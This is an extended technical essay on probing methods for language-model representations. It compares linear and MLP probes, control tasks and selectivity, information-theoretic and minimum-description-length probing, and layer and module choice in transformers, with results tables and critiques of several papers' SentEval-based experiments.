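Researchers still have to choose between linear and MLP probes. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both on word embeddings from Llama models. They reported the MLP results in the main text because their accuracy was higher, and put the linear results and a random-label control in appendices. Higher accuracy is a good reason to prefer the MLP only if the extra accuracy comes from the embedding.

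### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can learn something that the encoder cannot have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector of one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They build the control task as follows:

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the corpus.
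2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels, and test it on new sentences.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. Knowing English does not help predict the tag, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Memorising helps on the test set because most test words also occur in training. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus the share guessed correctly among the rest.

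The measure of interest is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. The MLPs had 1,000 units per hidden layer unless the table gives another size. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

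| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP with one hidden layer is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at tagging, but almost 22 points better at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's small advantage in tagging may come from its own capacity. The linear probe also memorises 71% of the random tags correctly.

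Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the tags of individual words, but not that it did so on the linguistic task. Real tags follow patterns, which a network may learn before it needs to memorise individual words.

The second task was to identify which word each word attaches to in the sentence's grammatical structure. The control version randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Hewitt and Liang compared MLPs with a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a learned matrix between them.

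| Probe | Attachment | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, 40% dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLP with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. In their discussion, Hewitt and Liang give 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without regularisation, but their table lists this figure under dropout. They make the same mistake for the MLP with two hidden layers, quoting 1.3 instead of 1.9. Without dropout, the bilinear probe's lead over this MLP is therefore 4.7 points, not 15.4.

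The MLPs are also three to five points more accurate than the bilinear probe on real attachments. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about syntax, and accept that a researcher may prefer an MLP for this task.

### Which restrictions reduce memorising

Hewitt and Liang tested several ways to restrict a probe. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well for tagging. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. For attachment, 50 units were enough.

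Weight decay, which penalises large weights as SentEval's L2 penalty does, also helped, but only at the right strength, which had to be found by trial and error. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 40,000 made tagging probes more selective, because real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones, but it made attachment probes much less accurate.

Dropout, the most popular restriction in earlier probing work, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective, and it slightly lowered their selectivity on tagging. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but made the MLPs more selective on attachment.

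These results cast doubt on the MLP recipe of Conneau and colleagues, which chooses the probe's settings by validation accuracy. Even its smallest network, with 50 hidden units, is five times as wide as the one that sufficed for 45 tags. Validation accuracy also does not penalise memorisation that helps on the validation sentences. The best probe width may well be different for sentence embeddings than for ELMo's word vectors, so the recipe needs its own test.

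### Two layers change places

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between representations. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two BiLSTM layers with an untrained BiLSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors:

| Vectors | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

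With a linear probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover closer to the word vectors. They also note that the second layer's MLP accuracy is no better than the untrained network's, although its selectivity is much higher.

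From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's tagging accuracy falls from 97.2% to 96.6%, and its control accuracy falls from 71.2% to 65.2%. On a less favourable reading, the second layer's selectivity is higher only because that layer preserves word identity less well. An encoder could raise its selectivity just by losing information about words, so selectivity is more useful for choosing among probes on one embedding than for ranking embeddings.

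The reversal also depends on the task and probe. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer is more selective than the first with all probes on both tasks, but on attachment their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### Why random labels tell us little about SentEval

Control tasks work because words recur. "Dog" may appear in hundreds of training sentences and dozens of test sentences, but a whole sentence from a novel rarely appears twice.

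If a researcher gives every sentence in SentEval's Tense task a random label, a strong probe may memorise all 100,000 training labels, but this will not help it with new sentences, whose labels were drawn independently. Any probe will therefore score about 50% on this control task. Averaged fastText vectors score 89.1% on Tense, so their selectivity (task accuracy minus control accuracy) would be about 39 points. This is just accuracy minus chance, so it does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

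*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies between 69% and 91% for probes on 13 language models that sorted retrieved evidence into three classes. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 32.6% and 34.1% for every model, or about one in three. This is a useful check that test labels have not leaked into training, but a probe of any strength should give the same result, so it doesn't show whether the original accuracy reflects the embedding or the probe.

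As a control, *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns each benchmark question a fixed random answer from four options. It reports a selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) above 25 percentage points as evidence that the result is not an artefact of the type of probe. But the evaluation uses five-fold cross-validation. If each question belongs to only one fold, expected control accuracy is 25% however strong the probe is, so the reported selectivity means only that real accuracy exceeds about 50%.

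This misuse is an easy mistake because short descriptions of the method often omit the recurring words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) accounts for them. Its classification tasks share words between training and test data, so a control probe can succeed by memorising those words. Its tasks on short word sequences share no sequences between the two sets, and the paper notes that memorising cannot help there.

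Belinkov considers it unclear how to apply control tasks to sentence-level properties. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, call control tasks inapplicable to sentence-level tasks. They use one for part-of-speech tagging in six African languages, but for news topics they compare their probes with probes on an untrained BiLSTM. This baseline shows what the encoder's training adds, but not how much of either score comes from the probe's own training.

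Labelling the main verbs at random would not help either. SentEval's tense task uses different main verbs for training and testing, so control accuracy would again be at chance. But the other words in the sentences recur across the two sets, and a probe can still memorise what they tend to indicate.

### What a sentence-level control could look like

A useful control label must depend on something that recurs in the test data and that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) built such controls from a token's position in a text.

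They studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run produced the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the state.

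Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- The origin control gives each position one random label, which all states at that position share. A probe can solve this task only by recognising positions and memorising their labels.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe can learn that rate and nothing more.

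These are the average AUROC scores over 25 reasoning tasks, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can evidently use position, but position explains only a small part of their success. The averages also mask a failure on a task about judging causes, where the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

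Jiang used a similar control for models that process sequences, shuffling whole series of labels between sequences. On a bracket-matching task, control accuracy stayed at about 24%, the accuracy expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

In SentEval, sentence length could replace position. A within-length control on Tense would shuffle the labels among sentences with the same number of words. Length alone gives 56.5% accuracy on this task, so a control probe that recovers length well should score about the same. A version of the origin control would randomly label each length from 5 to 28 words "past" or "present" and measure how well the probe learns these 24 arbitrary rules.

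The word-content data would allow an even closer copy of the original method, because the same 1,000 target words recur in training and test sentences. A researcher could randomly label half of these words "past" and the other half "present". To succeed on new sentences, the probe would have to identify the target word from the sentence embedding and map it to the label learned in training. SentEval includes none of these controls, but its data could be used for all of them.

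*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control that keeps the labels but replaces the hidden states with counts of short character sequences from the text, to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. The Naive Bayes baselines of Conneau and colleagues serve the same purpose for SentEval. These baselines test whether the task needs an embedding at all, but they provide little information about the probe's capacity.

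### Control accuracy also depends on the embedding

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) object that the embedding matters too.

They proposed an alternative to the usual probe. Instead of training a classifier on the hidden states of GPT-2, a language model, they put the sentence and the word in question into its input and let GPT-2 predict the label. They trained only a prefix, a series of vectors that goes before the input and steers the model towards the task. They compared this prompting method with an MLP and logistic regression, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

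| Method | Tagging, trained | Control, trained | Tagging, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8 points), which would make it the worst probe. On the random model, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by rejecting the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, since it drops with all three methods when the model's weights are random.

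The objection is sound, but it does not establish that prompting is the better probe. A prefix works through the 12 layers of GPT-2, and if those layers are random, it may be unable to steer them. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random model may hinder learning. The low score would then show that prefixes need a trained network, but they could still learn a lot when they have one. The comparison between the other two methods is also imperfect, because logistic regression used only the last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of layers.

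A length-based control in SentEval would clearly show the same dependence. A probe can recover the length range almost perfectly from the auto-encoder's embeddings, so it would probably also learn arbitrary labels for lengths well. Selectivity would then be low because the embedding preserves length, even if the probe were weak. A SentEval report should therefore give control accuracy next to task accuracy, not just the difference between them, and include the untrained encoder in both columns.

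### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for a weak probe altogether. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. For a balanced two-way task such as Tense, H(T) is 1 bit. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It follows that

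I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

Suppose a linear probe on Tense has a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits on new sentences, and an MLP has 0.30. The linear probe shows that the embedding contains at least 0.55 bits about tense, and the MLP shows that it contains at least 0.70. Both lower bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the real value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and an embedding encoding the property.

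They also object to control tasks. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The labels are also unnatural, because a control task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, while in English it can be a noun or a verb.

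But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if every sentence has a different representation, the representation has exactly as much mutual information with any property as the sentence itself does, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from it. An untrained BiLSTM very probably gives almost every sentence its own vector, so by this measure its vectors would contain as much information about tense as those of the best trained encoder. Averaged word vectors are an exception because they discard word order.

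Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They rearrange the terms:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones given R. A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate.

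In the equation, H(T) and I(T; R) are the same for any two encoders that give every sentence its own vector, so any difference in cross-entropy comes from the KL term. SentEval scores therefore compare how closely a particular probe, trained on 100,000 sentences, can approach the best possible predictions. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and think future research should define it more rigorously.

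Their own form of control fits SentEval better than random labels do. A control function c changes the representation and leaves the labels alone, and the gain is the information lost through the change:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c replaced BERT's vector for a word with a fixed vector for its word type, which removes the effect of context. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one with the best validation score. In English, BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech and fastText vectors left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It did better on grammatical relations in all 11, but the gain never exceeded about 12% of the total uncertainty.

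In some languages the estimated gain was negative. This is impossible in theory, because changing a representation cannot add information, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to training on limited data. So the results from even the strongest probe they could find partly reflected ease of learning.

A SentEval report along these lines would give results in bits instead of accuracy, search over many more probes than the current recipe, and subtract the result for a simpler version of the embedding. The average of the encoder's input word vectors would be a natural choice for that simpler version. The method doesn't need any label to recur, so it works for sentences without modification.

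Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions lead to nearly the same choice of probe, and Belinkov repeats this conclusion. Their theoretical argument assumes perfect randomisation and probes that fit both tasks equally well. Their empirical evidence is weak. Across more than 10,000 settings, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated similarly weakly with each other. The more natural conclusion is that the best probe by one criterion may be a poor one by another.

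### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure ease of extraction. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, sending that label takes −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits. At a probability of 0.5, it takes 1 bit. A good probe reduces the bits needed to send the labels, but Bob needs the probe too, so its complexity adds to the total.

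Online coding avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block.

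Take 1,000 labels from a two-way task and two made-up encoders:

| Labels | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder A, total | Encoder B, bits per label | Encoder B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | 330 | | 430 |

By the last block, the probes on both encoders predict equally well, and an ordinary probe trained on all the data might reach the same accuracy on each. But the probe on encoder B needed more examples to predict that well, so its code is 100 bits longer.

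Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment of Hewitt and Liang with an MLP that had two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With plain word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Without context, random tags should be easier to predict, because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on context. Voita and Titov are therefore too harsh in calling accuracy "wrong" here. It correctly measures how well the probe predicts the tags, and code length also includes the effort needed to reach that performance.

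The code for real tags is shorter on the first layer than on the second, so the first layer ranks higher by description length but lower by selectivity. The rankings can differ because selectivity rises when random tags become harder to learn, while the code length for real tags does not depend on the control task.

A second method, variational coding, does count the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but left 272 and 260 for the control task. The total code lengths were similar to those from online coding.

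Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Real tags had higher accuracy than random tags with some designs and lower accuracy with others, but they had the shorter description length every time. The ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while the ranking by description length did not.

Code length also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's layers above the word vectors, tagging accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. SentEval's untrained encoders also score close to trained ones on several tasks, so code length might reveal differences there that accuracy does not.

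Online coding would be fairly easy to add to SentEval. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step. With 100,000 sentences, this adds ten probes, trained on 100 to 50,000 sentences. Their training sets add up to about 100,000 sentences, so training them takes about as much computation as training one more probe on the full set. SentEval would then report a code length next to each accuracy. Word content would need a larger first block, because 100 sentences can cover at most 100 of its 1,000 target words.

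Code length still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, and the early blocks make it sensitive to how probes behave with little data. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that this behaviour can be misleading. They doubled the size of ELMo's word vectors by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information. With up to about 2,000 training examples, probes on the doubled vectors did better than probes on ELMo's first layer, although probes on the original vectors had always done worse than those on the first layer. After full training, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%).

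Part of such an effect is easy to calculate for an L2 penalty. A linear probe that needs a weight w on some number can put w/2 on each of its two copies. The penalty is then proportional to 2 × (w/2)² = w²/2, half of what it was. This smaller penalty can shorten the online code even though the copy adds no information about the sentence. Code lengths, like accuracies, should therefore be compared between embeddings of equal size.

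## Which vector should be probed in a model with many layers?

SentEval requires one vector per sentence. InferSent and SkipThought each produce exactly one, but a transformer produces a vector for every token at every layer, so whoever writes `batcher` has to pick one or combine several. SentEval's settings do not record this choice, so two groups can run the same tasks on the same model and probe different vectors.

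### The candidates

A transformer is a stack of blocks, usually called layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole stack, and each block adds to it twice. First an attention module adds information from other tokens, then a feedforward network adds the result of processing each token separately. In most current language models, a normalisation step rescales the vector before it enters each module.

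*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) records eight outputs in each block: the two normalised vectors, the output of the attention module, three stages of the feedforward network, and the residual stream after each addition. Qwen3 8B, one of the language models in the study, has 36 blocks, so it has 288 outputs. Each output has one vector per token. Users commonly take either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens, which gives 576 possible sentence embeddings from one model.

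In models that generate text from left to right, such as Qwen3 and Llama, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. An average over all tokens includes earlier vectors, which lack information about later words, but it may keep more information about individual words.

The two methods differ most at the input, before the first block. The last token of a SentEval sentence is usually a full stop, so its vector is the same for most sentences and a probe can learn very little from it (unless the model adds position information here, which would reveal the length). The average is an ordinary bag of vectors, the kind of embedding that scored 91.6% on word content (WC) with fastText. Plotted by layer, WC accuracy would therefore start near zero with the last token but could start near its maximum with the average.

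### Which layers carry which properties

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah ran the ten probing tasks on each of BERT's layers in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019). They found surface properties in the early layers, syntax in the middle and semantics towards the end, and this became the standard picture of a language model. It uses the task grouping of Conneau and colleagues, who counted tense and number as semantic.

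Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) repeat this summary but add that the pattern varies with the architecture and the method of analysis. For example, they averaged the token vectors at each layer for 20 idiomatic sentences and 20 conventional ones, such as "the dog is outside", and trained logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart. With Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% between layer 12 and the last layer, 16. With Gemma-3-1B, a model of about the same size, accuracy was highest at the input (85%) and fell close to chance by the last layer.

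The average at the input contains no context, so the 85% shows that individual words are enough to sort most of these sentences. Gemma's decline is harder to interpret because the classifier received only 15 of the 1,152 numbers in each vector. Bollepally and colleagues chose these 15 separately for each layer, by how much they contributed to the variation among sentences. The other 1,137 may still separate idioms from conventional sentences. With 40 sentences, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

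### Three recent recipes

Three papers use SentEval's probing data with their own classifiers. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) investigate why the middle layers of language models best predict brain activity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) disable parts of multilingual models and measure the effects. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) present a new sentence encoder.

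| | Cheng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Last token, residual stream, every layer | Average over tokens, final layer | Top node of a parse tree |
| Probe | Linear | MLP, 128 hidden units | MLP, 100 hidden units |
| Training | Adam, learning rate 0.005, 15 epochs | Adam, learning rate 0.001, 20 epochs, dropout | A separate probe for each task |
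| Tasks | WC, SentLen, BShift, SOMO, CoordInv | SentLen, TreeDepth, TopConst, CoordInv | All except BShift and SOMO |
| Changes | Three length classes instead of six | French and Chinese translations, some labels recomputed | WC left out of the average |

Both MLPs use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, instead of the sigmoid used in the 2018 recipe. Cheng et al. and Cui et al. fix their settings in advance and use the validation sentences only to choose the best epoch, whereas SentEval tunes the penalty for every encoder.

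Using the same probe training settings for every layer can distort a comparison of layers. Each block adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to grow with depth, and a learning rate that suits layer 5 may be wrong for layer 30. Part of the rise or fall in probe accuracy across layers could then come from the optimiser.

### Middle layers and the brain

The last layer of a language model is best for predicting the next word, but Cheng and colleagues found that layers nearer the middle best predict brain recordings of people listening to stories. They connect this to intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies once curvature is taken into account. For example, points on a rolled-up sheet of paper occupy three dimensions but have an intrinsic dimension of two.

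In six models from the OPT and Pythia families, intrinsic dimension peaked at or near the layers that best predicted brain activity. In OPT-1.3b, which has 24 layers, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 15, and the layers that best predicted two kinds of brain recording were 17 and 15.

Cheng and colleagues used the SentEval tasks to find out what the layers at the peak contain. Accuracy on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv was highest around the peak, while accuracy on SentLen and WC fell over the layers and was unrelated to the peak. They conclude that the middle layers build abstract features of meaning, and that these features explain the match with the brain better than next-word prediction does.

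This approach comes from earlier work. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues described the peak and linked it to the building of abstract features. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) then found that the peak is where models begin to distinguish sentences that look nearly identical but differ in syntax. Both teams used SentEval's data to probe the models layer by layer. Marco Baroni, who worked on both papers, also helped create the ten tasks in 2018.

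The three tasks that Cheng and colleagues call higher-order all require the probe to detect altered sentences. Language models learn to estimate how likely each word is, and a swapped or replaced word is often an unlikely one. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting signs of an unlikely word in the vector, without much information about meaning. Including the tense and number tasks, whose sentences are unaltered, would have helped to check this. So would probing an untrained copy of each model, since an untrained BiLSTM matched the trained ones on SOMO in 2018.

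The fall in WC may also be specific to the last token. In the later layers, the model turns this token's vector into a prediction of the next word, which may no longer require information about most of the earlier words. The earlier words' own vectors may still identify them, and an average over all tokens would include those vectors.

### Probing a damaged model

Cui and colleagues studied six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on English, Chinese and French novels and rated the importance of every weight θ for each language:

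importance = |θ| × Σ |gradient|

where the sum covers all training steps. A weight scores high if it is large and if changing it would have strongly affected the model's errors. They then set the 1% of weights with the highest total importance across the three languages to zero. This "core lesion" reduced the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60% on average.

Probing accuracy fell on all four tasks in all three languages, with the largest drops on TopConst and CoordInv. Cui and colleagues conclude that the deleted weights support more than surface statistics about words, and describe the damage as selective for syntactic and hierarchical structure.

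The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is doubtful because accuracy on sentence length fell too. The lesion also raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 150,000 here, so the damaged model did far worse than guessing uniformly. Such general damage might make almost any information harder to read from the final layer, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it could also explain part of the loss in brain prediction. They suggest comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally but remove different weights.

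Translation further complicates comparisons between the languages. Cui and colleagues translated the English probing sentences and recomputed labels that translation could change, but they explain the procedure only for sentence length, which they counted again in the new language. Translation can also undo SentEval's controls. Conneau and colleagues selected sentences so that tree depth would not depend on length, but it may depend on length in the Chinese translations.

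### A vector built from a parse tree

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher build the sentence embedding from another model's word vectors. A parser first divides the sentence into a tree of nested phrases. Their network then combines word vectors into phrase vectors and continues up the tree until one vector remains. At each step it computes 64 numbers for syntax and 1,024 for meaning, and the numbers for syntax adjust how it computes those for meaning. A network that sets another network's parameters this way is called a hypernetwork.

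They trained the encoder on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with six tasks that need no human labels, such as naming the type of a phrase and regenerating its text. They excluded BShift and SOMO because a parser may fail on altered sentences. The table shows some of their results as percentages. SBERT-WK combines vectors from several of BERT's layers. The last column is calculated from their published scores.

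| Embedding | TreeDepth | TopConst | CoordInv | WC | Average without WC | Average with WC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged RoBERTa vectors | 42.9 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 62.6 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| New encoder on RoBERTa vectors | 48.8 | 87.1 | 73.9 | 40.9 | 81.9 | 76.8 |
| SBERT-WK | 45.4 | 79.2 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| InferSent | 45.1 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 89.7 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| SkipThought | 41.2 | 82.8 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 77.7 |

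Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that their embeddings encode more linguistic information than the alternatives. This conclusion depends on excluding the WC task, because three older encoders score higher when it is included.

They treat WC as an outlier because recent models do badly on it and because its 1,000 classes make overfitting more likely. But their MLP has only about 209,000 weights on this task, while logistic regression on the same vectors would have more than a million. The MLP's narrow hidden layer is a more likely problem, since logistic regression did better on WC in 2018. They used the same probe for all the encoders, however, so the drop from 62.6% to 40.9% still indicates that individual words are harder to recover from the new encoder's vectors.

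The parse tree also gives the encoder an advantage on TreeDepth and TopConst, whose labels describe such a tree. The labels come from a different parser, but two parsers agree on many sentences and may share some errors. The encoder scores 87.1% on TopConst, which, like Seq2Tree's score, is above the human bound of 84.0%.

### Comparing scores between papers

All three papers use SentLen and CoordInv, but at least one uses different classes for SentLen. The English version of CoordInv is the only test they share unchanged, and they apply it with different models, vectors and probes, any of which could explain a higher score. InferSent scores 70.3% on CoordInv in the table above but 65.8% with Wieting and Kiela's logistic regression (they also retrained InferSent, which may explain part of the gap). This 4.5-point gap is larger than the new encoder's two-point lead over SkipThought on the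 same task.

Comparisons within a paper are safer. The layers of one model have vectors of equal length, and Cheng and colleagues probed them all in the same way. Cui and colleagues used one procedure for the intact and the damaged model. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also used the same probe for every encoder, but the vectors they compared differ in length: 300 numbers for averaged GloVe, 1,088 for their own embeddings and 4,800 for SkipThought.

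### Searching every layer and module

Odonnat and colleagues made the most thorough search for the best vector, although they did not use SentEval's tasks. They tested nine language models, with 284 blocks in total, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They evaluated eight outputs per block on 24 classification tasks from MTEB's multilingual version, for a total of 54,528 evaluations. They averaged the vectors over all tokens except special ones and trained logistic regression on 8 to 16 examples per class, repeating this ten times.

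They measured the gain at layer ℓ and module m against the residual stream after the last block:

gain(ℓ, m) = accuracy(ℓ, m) − accuracy(last layer, residual stream)

The best combination of layer and module gained between 2.0 and 4.1 points, depending on the model. For eight of the nine models, the best module was LN2, the normalised vector that enters the feedforward network. LN2 worked best around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and close to 50% of the way through the other two families. Odonnat and colleagues therefore propose always using LN2 at 60% depth, which is the 19th block in a model with 32.

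The table gives average accuracy over the 24 tasks for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, LN2 | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
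| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The rule gained 2.4 points on average across all nine models and recovered 86% of the largest possible gain. Moving to 60% depth without changing the module gained only 0.5 points. Most studies of layers, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, cover only the residual stream.

LN2 contains hardly any information that the residual stream lacks. It is the residual stream after the attention module, with each token's vector rescaled to a standard size and each dimension multiplied by a learned weight. But rescaling can change the average of the token vectors. For example, the average of (100, 0) and (0, 1) is (50, 0.5), which mostly reflects the first token. After rescaling, both tokens count equally. The size of the numbers also affects MTEB's classifier, because its regularisation penalty is fixed.

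The study contains a way to test this explanation, because the first normalised vector in each block is a rescaled copy of the previous block's output. If that vector performs almost as well as LN2, rescaling accounts for most of the gain. Odonnat and colleagues report that it was not the best module for any of the nine models, but that does not show how close it came to LN2.

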